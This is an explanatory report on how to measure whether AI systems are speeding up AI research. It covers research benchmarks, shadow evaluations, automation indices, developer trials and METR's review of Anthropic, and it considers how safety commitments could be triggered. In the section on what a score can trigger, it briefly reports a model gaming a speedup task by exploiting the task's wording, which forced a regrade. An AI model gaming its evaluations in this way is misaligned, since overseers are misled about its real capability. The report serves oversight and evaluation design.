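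The signatories are less certain of an intelligence explosion than the headlines suggested. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), citing Axios, reports that they accept that hardware limits, tasks that are hard to automate, and diminishing returns could slow or prevent one. It also reports that the company scientists signed in a personal capacity. Those scientists know the internal evidence better than most people. Their employers might gain from a reputation for powerful AI, but the scientists also asked for embedded auditors and a speed limit on their own industry, which would not obviously help those employers sell products.

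This warning is compatible with the economists' estimate. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback can sustain itself now, while Chan, Winter and colleagues consider what happens when AI can do nearly all of the research. Published forecasts also address different questions. In May 2026, *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) put the chance of an AI that could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028 at over 60 percent. In an August 2025 METR survey, the median expert put the chance that the growth of effective compute would triple in speed by 2029 at 20 percent, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of predictions) put it at 8 percent. These forecasts may not conflict, because full automation could arrive without tripling the pace, though the survey is also nine months older.

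CSET doubts that new data will settle the matter, because researchers start from different assumptions about how AI research works and can reach opposite conclusions from the same figures. An intelligence explosion may therefore be hard to detect or rule out in advance. That is awkward for a commitment whose trigger is meant to be recognisable to people who disagree about the future.

### The ability is useful, and it also speeds up safety work

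Speeding up AI research harms nobody directly, unlike helping to build a weapon. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI able to build itself could bring enormous good in science and healthcare, but might also raise the risk of people losing control. A developer that stopped using such a model would delay those benefits. It would also lose the model's help with safety research, and so might take longer to finish the safeguard it was waiting for.

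This objection is partly right. Suppose the 12-month safeguard consists of eight months of research and four months of work that AI can't speed up, such as negotiating with customers and training staff. At triple speed the research takes 2.7 months, so the safeguard is ready after 6.7 months. In that time models make as much progress as they would have made in 20 months at the old pace, compared with 36 if the safeguard still took 12 months. That is still more than the original 12, entirely because of the four months of work that AI didn't speed up.

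But safety research may speed up less than capability research. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check. A researcher who makes training more efficient can measure the saving the same day, but one who claims that a model has no hidden aims may have no comparable test. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* also raises the problem of how much research people would have to supervise. If AI systems produce 100 times as many results and the number of reviewers stays the same, reviewers can spend one-hundredth as much time on each result, or they have to trust other AI systems to review the work.

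*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing data, mostly from benchmarks, may not show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety. The answer affects what a developer should do at the threshold. If safety work keeps pace with capability work, requiring the developer to spend a large part of its AI labour on safeguards might be enough. If safety work falls behind, the developer would also need to slow capability work, for instance with a waiting period between models. A developer that measures only the speedup in its capability research can't tell which situation it is in.

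## Tests that set AI systems research tasks

The most direct way to test whether a model can do AI research is to give it research tasks. METR published the best-known test of this kind, RE-Bench, in November 2024. It has seven problems in research engineering, the practical work of building and tuning machine-learning systems. According to *SEAR* (2026), a robotics paper, an agent receives a system and has to improve its performance within a time limit. On most of the problems, the agent also gets a program that measures exactly how good its current solution is (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, *PaperBench*, 2025), which researchers seldom have.

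METR gave human experts the same problems, eight hours for each attempt, and instructions to score as high as they could. To use the results in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR had to turn the scores into passes and fails. For each of six problems, it set the pass mark at the average score of the people who had worked for seven to nine hours, so some of the experts must have failed. The experts could use AI tools, which may have raised the pass mark and made the models look weaker.

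### One scale for different problems

One problem might measure seconds and another might count errors, so RE-Bench places each result between a starting solution and a good reference solution:

score = (result − start) ÷ (reference − start)

The starting solution scores 0 and the reference scores 1. An agent that beats the reference scores above 1.

Anthropic runs a similar test on each new model. It gives Claude a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

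The table uses the person's result as the reference and assumes, for illustration, that the original program takes an hour to run.

| Result | Running time | Score by minutes saved | Score by doublings of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original program | 60 minutes | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 20 minutes | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Skilled person, 4 to 8 hours | 15 minutes | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 69 seconds | 1.31 | 2.85 |

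Mythos Preview did about 30 percent better than the person when scored by minutes saved, which matter to someone waiting for a single run. It did nearly three times as well when scored by doublings of speed, which matter more to someone who wants to fit in as many experiments as possible. If a commitment set its threshold at 1.5 times the person's score, Mythos Preview would have crossed it only on the doublings scale.

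Anthropic warns against treating the 52 as a real gain in training speed, because the figure depends heavily on how much room for improvement the original code leaves. Anthropic considers the comparisons with earlier models and with a person more informative. In 11 months, Claude went from slightly below what a person achieves in a working day to far above it. But the comparison does not show how far a person would get in a week.

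### The time limit can decide who wins

On RE-Bench, AI agents beat the experts when both had little time but fell behind when both had more. Starace and colleagues at OpenAI found the same pattern with PaperBench, a test in which agents try to reproduce the results of 20 papers from a leading 2024 machine-learning conference. The agents must write all the code themselves, without looking at the papers' original code.

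Reproducing a paper has no single measure of success, so OpenAI worked with an author of each paper to break the task into small requirements, 8,316 across all the papers. Another AI model marks each requirement as met or not met, and the score is a weighted average. If a paper's first main result counts three times as much as its second, an agent that meets half the requirements for the first and all of them for the second scores (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) ÷ 4, or 62.5 percent. Agents also get credit for writing correct code that they never run, so a score of 50 percent doesn't mean an agent reproduced half of the findings.

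OpenAI's o1 model scored higher than people in the early hours but made little progress after the first hour. The people started slowly, perhaps because they were still reading the paper, but had overtaken the model after 24 hours. On three of the papers, the people scored 41.4 percent after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6 percent for o1. The comparison favours the people somewhat, since OpenAI took the best of three human attempts at each paper but averaged the model's attempts.

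Far stronger models have appeared since, but these results still show that a commitment based on such a test has to fix the time limit in advance. With a limit of a few hours, o1 would have looked better than a person with a doctorate in machine learning, but it would have looked clearly worse with a limit of two days. Even two days is short for a research project.

PaperBench scores also depend heavily on how a model is prompted and run. In OpenAI's main setup, agents could stop early, and o1 scored 13.2 percent across all 20 papers. When OpenAI made it use all its time and prompted it to work step by step, it scored 24.4 percent. The same changes lowered the score of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 21.0 to 16.1 percent, so testing with only one setup would have underestimated one of the two models.

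### Competitions and repeat experiments

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's other test of this kind, uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a dataset. The agent has 24 hours and one graphics chip for each competition. Software then compares its predictions with the original competitors' results. The agent earns a medal if it would have placed in roughly the top 10 percent of a very large competition or the top 40 percent of a small one.

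The best agent at launch, which used OpenAI's o1-preview, won a medal in 16.9 percent of the competitions. With eight attempts at each, it won at least one medal in 34.1 percent. That figure would have been about 77 percent if every attempt had an independent 16.9 percent chance. Instead, the agent mostly won medals in the same competitions, usually those where a well-known method was enough. The scaffold mattered even more than on PaperBench, with GPT-4o's medal rate ranging from 0.8 to 8.7 percent across three scaffolds.

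Recent scores are much higher but hard to compare with that first result. *EurekAgent* (2026) reports medals in six of seven competitions (85.7 percent), which its designers chose from the 22 simplest and ran once each. That result is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true rate as low as 42 percent. *Praxist* (2026) covers all 75 competitions but also runs each only once, so it is unclear how much its medal rates would vary between runs. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) compares seven agents on 18 machine-learning research tasks, with three runs of each, and finds that the gaps between the leading agents are small compared with the error. A threshold set between two such agents could therefore give different answers when the test is repeated.

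Agents might also remember the answers, because many winning Kaggle solutions are public. OpenAI checked this by rewriting the competition descriptions so that a model would be less likely to recognise them. GPT-4o's medal rate hardly changed, at 8.4 percent with the rewritten descriptions and 8.5 percent with the originals, but OpenAI did not say this would hold for later models.

Other tests start from published research. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) uses AIRS-Bench, which takes 20 tasks from papers that held the best published result on some problem. An agent gets the data and 24 hours on one chip, but no starting code. Its score runs from 0 for the worst result any agent obtained to 1 for the best published result, and improvements near perfection earn more credit. If the worst agent is right 60 percent of the time and the best published method 96 percent, an agent that is right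 90 percent of the time scores 0.6, compared with 0.83 on a linear scale. The last few errors are often the hardest to remove, so the lower score is probably fairer.

CORE-Bench is easier than PaperBench because the agent receives a paper's code and data and only has to rerun them. Anthropic reports that AI systems' scores on CORE-Bench rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to nearly perfect 15 months later. Agents still needed help beyond the initial setup in six of the 25 reproductions that they and researchers worked on together for *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026).

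Developers also run their own research tasks and publish the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 lists six: writing low-level code for AI chips, forecasting time series, training a model by reinforcement learning on text, training a language model, teaching a four-legged robot to move and building a compiler. The card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists the same six, along with a second set of tasks and a survey of staff who used the model. Software can score all six, which MLE-bench acknowledges is a serious limitation. It notes that real AI research may have no clear problem statement, and that finding the right data and the right measure is part of the job.

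### Research without a score to improve

Anthropic came closer to real research in an experiment on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Claude agents proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another. Anthropic measured progress as the share closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in roughly a week, while the agents closed 97 percent.

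The agents worked for 800 hours in total, perhaps ten times as long as the two people if they worked ordinary weeks, and used about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents were free to choose their methods, but they always had a score to measure their progress. The winning method did not transfer cleanly to Anthropic's full-scale models.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on research tasks without a numerical target. It uses a method called shadow evaluation, applied to two unpublished papers submitted to the leading AI conference NeurIPS. Each paper's authors supplied a central research question, an agent wrote its own paper on that question, and one of the original authors graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would. The agent can't look up the answer because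 it isn't public, and the grader has spent months on the same question.

One question was whether developers could split a model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing its weights. The other was how to detect, without the correct answers, when a certain kind of model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for renting chips, and full web access.

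The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing and ran hundreds of experiments. The research team stepped in only to fix a fault in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a clearer rewrite. Before the experiment, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

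Both papers failed. On a scale of 1 to 6, the authors gave the paper on personality a 2 and the paper on tables a 1. They thought the agents' initial ideas were reasonable and close to their own early ones. The agents went wrong when an idea didn't work at once. The first agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The second tried and rejected six approaches within 14 hours on the basis of weak tests, then wrote a paper arguing that the approach it had been asked to find could not work, even though it still had 110 hours left.

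The agents could ask other AI models to review their drafts, and these reviews identified many of the faults that the human authors later found. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. Each time, the agents added caveats or narrowed their claims rather than starting again. They left more than half of their model budget unspent. When the team repeated the second experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own scaffold, the agent instead used up the whole $3,000 in just over two days, but its paper had most of the same weaknesses.

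The test used only two research questions. By the earlier formula for a string of failures, two rejections in two attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to 78 percent. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Some of the team's leaders openly doubt that runaway self-improvement is near. But the scores, a 1 and a 2, were not borderline, and apart from the grades, the published logs show that the agents failed to change course. The larger uncertainty is whether stronger models would fail in the same way. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's best model, Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited what it would do in frontier AI research. If other developers do the same, outsiders will find it hard to measure this ability in any public model.

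Some developers of AI research systems have instead submitted AI-written papers to conferences without telling the reviewers who wrote them. In 2025, one system's paper met the acceptance bar for a workshop, and its developers withdrew it as agreed beforehand. This method avoids the graders' bias but makes the result depend heavily on chance. Experiments at NeurIPS suggest that different reviewers would reject about half of the accepted papers. A company can also submit many papers and announce only the successes. If each paper had a 20 percent chance of acceptance, ten submissions would produce at least one acceptance 89 percent of the time.

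Some evidence suggests that models' research judgement is improving. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn while working with Claude. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. It preferred the suggestion 51 percent of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64 percent of the time for Mythos Preview. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. A model that usually improves on a researcher's mistakes could therefore still make things worse if it replaced the researcher.

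### What a score can trigger

As with the biology questions, a low score on these tests is stronger evidence than a high one. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its new model could greatly speed up AI research. Suppose a model with this ability would pass a set of scored tasks 95 percent of the time, and a model without it would pass half the time because the tasks leave out so much of research. A pass raises the developer's estimate only from 20 to 32 percent, while a fail lowers it to about 2 percent.

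If weak elicitation cut the pass rates to 60 percent for models with the ability and 30 percent for models without it, a fail would lower the estimate only from 20 to about 12 percent. The large differences between scaffolds on PaperBench and MLE-bench suggest that weak elicitation is a realistic worry. A pass also becomes less informative as the tests become easier. If 90 percent of models without the ability passed, a pass would raise the estimate from 20 to just 21 percent.

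A passing score can also overstate what a model achieved. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a LessWrong post, describes Anthropic's Fable model trying to speed up the training of a small image classifier. Some of the gain was real, but an audit found that some came from changes that exploited the wording of the task, and people had to regrade the result. Scoring by software takes little effort partly because nobody has to read the solution, so a high score that is meant to trigger burdensome measures needs a human check.

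A commitment can therefore use scored tasks to decide when closer testing is necessary. If a model fails them after serious elicitation, the developer has a decent reason to skip the expensive tests until the next model. If it passes, the developer should move on to harder tests, such as shadow evaluations.

Failing a shadow evaluation is less reassuring than failing a set of scored tasks. A model that can't make a simple training program faster is unlikely to speed up AI research much, but one that can't write a NeurIPS paper alone might still speed it up. Anthropic argues that paradigm-shifting ideas come years apart and that most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of frontier AI development needs open-ended research rather than steady improvement on a clear measure.

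How much a high score means depends on the share of researchers' time that goes to work with a clear measure. By the same arithmetic as for Anthropic's 26 percent, an AI that instantly did all of this work would make research 1.25 times as fast if the work took up 20 percent of researchers' time, and five times as fast if it took up 80 percent. A perfect benchmark score could go with either speedup, so someone has to look at how the company's researchers spend their time to find out which applies.

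## Measuring whether AI research is in fact getting faster

Anthropic acknowledged in June 2026 that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI research, because the direct evidence is inside the companies. Some of that evidence has since become public. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development. Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports from the company's share-offering documents that each engineer contributed on average more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used the company's best internal model thought AI made them about 12 times as productive. It also gives METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved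 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

These figures could all be accurate, because they measure different things: the share of the work that AI does, the output of a research group, how fast people complete single tasks, and how fast models improve. Only the last determines how long people have to prepare for more capable models. It also takes the longest to measure, so people often argue from the other three.

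### From faster tasks to faster research

When AI speeds up only part of the work, the rest limits the gain. If *f* is the share of working time that AI speeds up and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f* ÷ *s*)

If AI makes 80 percent of a 100-hour project 10 times faster, those 80 hours shrink to 8, but the other 20 remain. The project then takes 28 hours, so it goes about 3.6 times faster overall. Engineers call this limit on the overall speedup Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic encountered this limit when Claude began to produce code faster than people could review it.

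Waiting for experiments reduces the gain further. If the same 100 hours of work come with 100 hours of waiting, the project takes 128 hours instead of 200, which is only 1.6 times faster.

| Share of work that AI speeds up | Speed-up of that share | Speed-up of all the work | Speed-up of the project, if half of it was waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | Instant | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 10 times | 1.8 | 1.3 |
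| 80% | 10 times | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| 80% | Instant | 5 | 1.7 |
| 95% | 10 times | 6.9 | 1.7 |

The same formula can reconcile the staff's 12 with METR's 1.9. If people work 12 times as fast, but 48 percent of the time it previously took to improve a model was spent on things they can't speed up, such as training runs, then models improve 1.9 times as fast. But working 3 times as fast, with 29 percent of the time spent on such things, would also give 1.9. The rate at which models improve therefore can't confirm the staff's estimate of their own speedup.

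### The share of work that AI does

Anthropic built its R&D Automation Index by reviewing internal work records, including Slack messages, and rating how far AI had automated different research and development tasks. The ratings use a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint reports that the share of work at AL4 rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

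Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. A newer model might rate the same records more generously than an older one, which would raise the index even if the work hadn't changed. Anthropic could check for this by having each new model re-rate the old records and having people rate a random sample. The company plans to let independent evaluators monitor its key metrics, according to Raj in *AI is now building AI*.

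Even with perfect ratings, the index can jump when little time has been saved. Suppose a task that once took a person 10 hours takes 2 hours at AL3 and 1 hour at AL4. If all of a company's work starts at AL3 and 26 percent of it moves to AL4, the average time falls from 2 hours to 1.74. The index rises from 0 to 26 percent, while the work gets 15 percent faster. The headline figure leaves out the larger saving, from 10 hours to 2, which came with the earlier move to AL3.

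AI also changes which work a company does. When AI makes code cheaper, people order code that nobody would have paid a programmer to write. For this reason, a commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, calls the fraction of work done by AI a relatively useless measure. The commenter prefers measures of "labor acceleration", which is roughly how much faster the staff would have to work without AI to get the same benefit, though these measures are imperfect too.

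The share of code that AI writes has the same flaw as a measure. Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to Rai. If an engineer still writes 100 useful lines a day and an AI adds 900 lines of one-off charts and extra tests, AI has written 90 percent of the code, but the engineer may be only slightly more productive. A post on Redwood Research's blog includes a guess that a 90 percent share would come with a productivity gain of less than twofold.

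*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by Chan, Padarath and colleagues, proposes several other metrics, including capital's share of AI research spending. If companies replace researchers with AI, they should spend more of their money on computing and less on salaries. Anthropic's share-offering documents allow a crude version of this measure for the whole company. The value of its internal Claude use, at the prices customers pay, first exceeded monthly personnel expenses (not counting stock-based pay) in April 2026. That value grew more than 250-fold between January and September. Nothing else at the company grew on that scale, so spending on AI labour is a poor measure of what that labour achieves.

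### Trials with and without AI

The cleanest way to measure whether AI speeds up a task is a randomized trial. METR ran one with experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task, and the developers recorded how long each one took. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed.

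METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. It collected data from 57 developers, including 10 from the first trial, on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February.

| Trial | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
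| Late 2025, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

An 18 percent cut in time means people work about 1.2 times as fast. But both of the later intervals include zero effect, and METR considers the data an unreliable measure of how AI was affecting developers' speed by then.

The study ran into trouble because people no longer wanted to work without AI. More of them refused to take part, especially since METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30 and 50 percent of the participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said he avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

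Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 20 hours by hand. AI would save one hour on each of nine tasks and 18 hours on the tenth. If he submits all ten to the trial, the measured saving is 27 hours out of 200, or 13.5 percent. If he leaves out the tenth, it is 9 hours out of 180, or 5 percent. METR thinks its estimates are probably too low for this reason, although only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing.

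Two smaller problems were that some developers didn't finish tasks for which METR had forbidden AI, and some couldn't say how long a task had taken because they had worked on something else while an agent ran. METR is considering shorter and more intensive trials, perhaps with higher pay. It could also assign each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. That would stop participants from picking tasks, but even more people might refuse to join, and the trial would be less able to detect a real effect.

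An AI company running a trial on its own researchers would face the same difficulties, and it would also have to delay its own projects. Published trials are also slow. METR's came out six months after it began, when developers were already replacing the tools it had tested. It also studied software maintenance rather than AI research, so its results don't transfer directly. Occasional small trials could still help a company check how much its staff overestimate their own speed.

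Without trials, companies ask their staff how much AI speeds up their work. METR found in its early trial that developers' estimates of their own speed-up can be quite unreliable. METR (2026) also reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and decided that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions. METR added that the report's argument left out the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research well before automating all of it.

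The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported earlier in 2026 drew a similar complaint. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that the company hadn't made clear what the figure meant or how seriously it had run the survey. The post still calls careful surveys one of the best tools available, especially for models the public can't use. The October polls, by contrast, were informal votes on Slack, and METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

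### What a research group gets done

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition includes no required success rate or limit on human direction, so an outsider would struggle to show that OpenAI had declared the goal met too early or too late.

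In the accompanying data, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks its researchers gave them, and excluded the cases where the classifier couldn't tell. Over the last six months of data, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The time saved depends on how long the interventions take. If a researcher spends half an hour setting up and checking a six-hour task, and another half hour correcting the agent, she finishes it six times as fast as she would without the agent. If correcting the agent takes three hours instead, she finishes only 1.7 times as fast.

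OpenAI says that success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. Ramez Naam, who had estimated that agents could reliably do only very short real tasks, thought the trend on OpenAI's research tasks was flat. Success rates are an awkward measure of progress because researchers who trust their agents more will give them harder work. Sorting tasks by how long they would take a person only partly corrects for this.

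Hours of agent work are even weaker evidence of faster research. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. At Anthropic, interactive agents worked six times as many hours as the people directing them, but spent about 80 percent of their session time waiting for those people, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026) reports that in some teams, reading everything the agents produced in such sessions could have taken more than half the working week.

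The number of experiments per researcher is a better measure of research speed. At OpenAI it reached a record in August 2026, but the company notes that its computing power had also grown a great deal. Some of OpenAI's incidental evidence is more persuasive, because nobody would have thought to inflate it. During 2026, attendance fell at the office hours that several teams held for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. This suggests that agents have removed a real delay, but it doesn't show how long the delay was.

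OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work. Every type grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the total. Agents in the shadow evaluations similarly failed to decide what to do when an idea didn't work. If planning is the slow part of research, a group could double its code and experiments without doubling its discoveries.

### The rate at which models improve

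The most important quantity to measure is how much AI accelerates progress, and Anthropic's criterion is a sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September 2026, Anthropic judged that it had not met this criterion. The card put the speed-up at 1.5-fold or more, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement). The card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, gave a figure of 1.7-fold.

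METR then did its own assessment, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to measure progress. From 12 August to 29 October, it had access to Anthropic's data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and it interviewed staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimates the acceleration at 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After allowing for other sources of uncertainty, METR thought the true acceleration on well-defined tasks could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher than the Haiku card's because METR included new models that Anthropic had not yet released.

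Those models also help explain why informed people disagreed so sharply in September. Naam, working from public evidence, asked where the intelligence explosion was, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI was advancing "drastically faster". Mowshowitz concedes that anyone who looked only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged. He thinks the internal results rule that out. Three of the unreleased models finished training between July and October, so Naam could not have taken them into account.

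Adding internal models can also mislead. If a company dates its older models by their public release and its newest ones by the end of training, the newest seem to arrive early. A three-month shift would make 15 months of ordinary progress appear to fit into 12, which looks like a 1.25-fold acceleration. A fair comparison must date every model the same way.

METR warned that progress may have been unusually slow between 2023 and 2025, the period it used for comparison. If the normal pace was 25 percent higher than the one METR used, the acceleration falls from 1.9 to about 1.5. METR also noted that the index relies on tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement.

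### How much of it is due to AI

Evidence that progress has accelerated doesn't establish that AI caused it. Nobody can compare Anthropic with an otherwise identical company that didn't use AI. Anthropic's headcount grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, and the company introduced its agents during that growth rather than in a controlled experiment.

However, growth in spending could explain the acceleration only if staff or computing power had started growing faster than before. The Indian Express reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. That removes the most obvious rival explanation, but computing power for experiments, a larger staff or one unusually good idea could each have contributed. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI and called that number very uncertain too.

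Whether Anthropic has met its criterion depends on how one reads "attributable". On a strict reading, AI's contribution alone must double the pace of progress. If AI caused 80 percent of the 0.9 increase in an acceleration of 1.9, it alone raised the pace to about 1.7, short of a doubling. Taking 80 percent of the acceleration at each end of the confidence interval gives 1.4 and 2.4. The total acceleration would have to reach 2.25 to meet the strict reading. On a looser reading, the criterion is met if progress has roughly doubled and AI is the main reason.

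Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, compared her colleagues' report with Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. The report's central estimate is too close to the threshold to settle the question by itself. In June, Marcus reasonably objected in *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog* that Anthropic had shown only faster coding under human control. People do still control the research, and METR heard that most of it advances with AI assistance rather than through fully autonomous work. But METR also found that the models themselves have been improving faster, which answers the objection because more code alone would not show this.

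### Choosing a measure for the trigger

A trigger based on the rate of improvement is slow to go off. Suppose an index normally rises by one point a month and each model's score could be three points too high or too low. If the pace doubles, the extra progress after three months is three points, which might be noise. After six months it is six points, which is probably not noise, but by then the company has made as much progress as it used to make in a year. METR's inspection took another 11 weeks. Requiring the acceleration to be "sustained" adds to the delay, because someone has to wait to see whether it lasts.

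An average over a year also doesn't show the pace at the end of the year. The average would be 1.9 times the old pace whether the new pace held steady at 1.9 or climbed evenly from 1 to 2.8. The two cases require very different responses, and a developer has to look at its most recent models to tell which one it is in.

The share of work that AI leads gives an earlier signal. Anthropic's figure rose from almost nothing to 26 percent in six months, and the company can update it without waiting for a new model. The share is too easy to influence, and too loosely connected to progress, to be the sole basis for requiring a company to stop, but it could be used to set when outside inspections begin. For instance, a rule might require an inspection when AI leads 10 percent of the work and another each time the share doubles. The inspectors would then estimate the rate of improvement, and their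 estimate would trigger the response.

Code output and agent hours are poor triggers, since a company could exceed any limit on them without much progress, and randomised trials are too slow. Outsiders can also watch markets. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (May 2026), Todd considered benchmark scores, AI companies' revenue and the price of computing, which should rise if algorithms improve quickly relative to the supply of chips. He judged that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly. Such signs help check companies' claims, but too many other things affect them for them to be part of a commitment. For example, one company's revenue may surge because it has taken customers from another.

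To check a claim about whether progress has doubled, outsiders would need the scores of all internal models, the dates their training ended, and separate records of the computing power used for training and for experiments. They would also need staff numbers, the exact survey questions, and a sample of the work records behind any automation index. They would also want to know whether safety research was keeping up. Anthropic has published one relevant figure, which is that safety work received about 6 percent of the computing power used for AI research and development in a sample week in July. The company cautions that computing power is an imperfect measure of effort on safety.

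Very little of this is public. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That reason is hard to dismiss, since other developers could use a published method to speed up their own research. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. A second group of inspectors could examine the same records and publish its own estimate without revealing the methods. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to its employees'. METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, so a common rule based on the rate of improvement would require other developers to open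 their records in the same way.

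## What the agreed response can be

Once a test or inspection shows that a developer has passed a threshold, the developer has to do what it promised, which could range from telling a government to stopping work. Milder commitments cost less and so are easier to keep, but some do nothing about a model that speeds up AI research inside the company. The parties also need to agree in advance on what would end the response. Otherwise they will have to settle that while the developer is losing money every week it waits.

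### Telling a government, and letting reviewers in

Notifying a government gives officials time to act, though it doesn't remove any danger. It takes a day if the company knows which office to tell and that office has people who can judge the evidence. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) explains that METR, where Painter is policy director, originally proposed an exception to a pause on the condition that the developer notify the authorities. A developer that uses this exception to pass its own threshold should also call for the state to intervene and tell its staff and the public that the danger is no longer hypothetical.

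A UK government representative asked Painter what a company should call for in that situation. Painter declined to be specific because he wanted governments to feel free to be stricter than companies would be with themselves. That is a fair reason, but notification works much better if the government has already decided what it will do, because an official without a plan has to improvise when the warning arrives.

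Outside review guards against a company misreading or misreporting its own results. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes Amodei's September 2026 proposal for embedded evaluators, outsiders with ongoing, employee-like access who check whether a company follows its stated safety practices. They need to be in place before a test shows that a threshold has been crossed, because outside review takes time. METR's inspection of Anthropic took 11 weeks, and if time horizons double every four months, they grow by more than half in that time.

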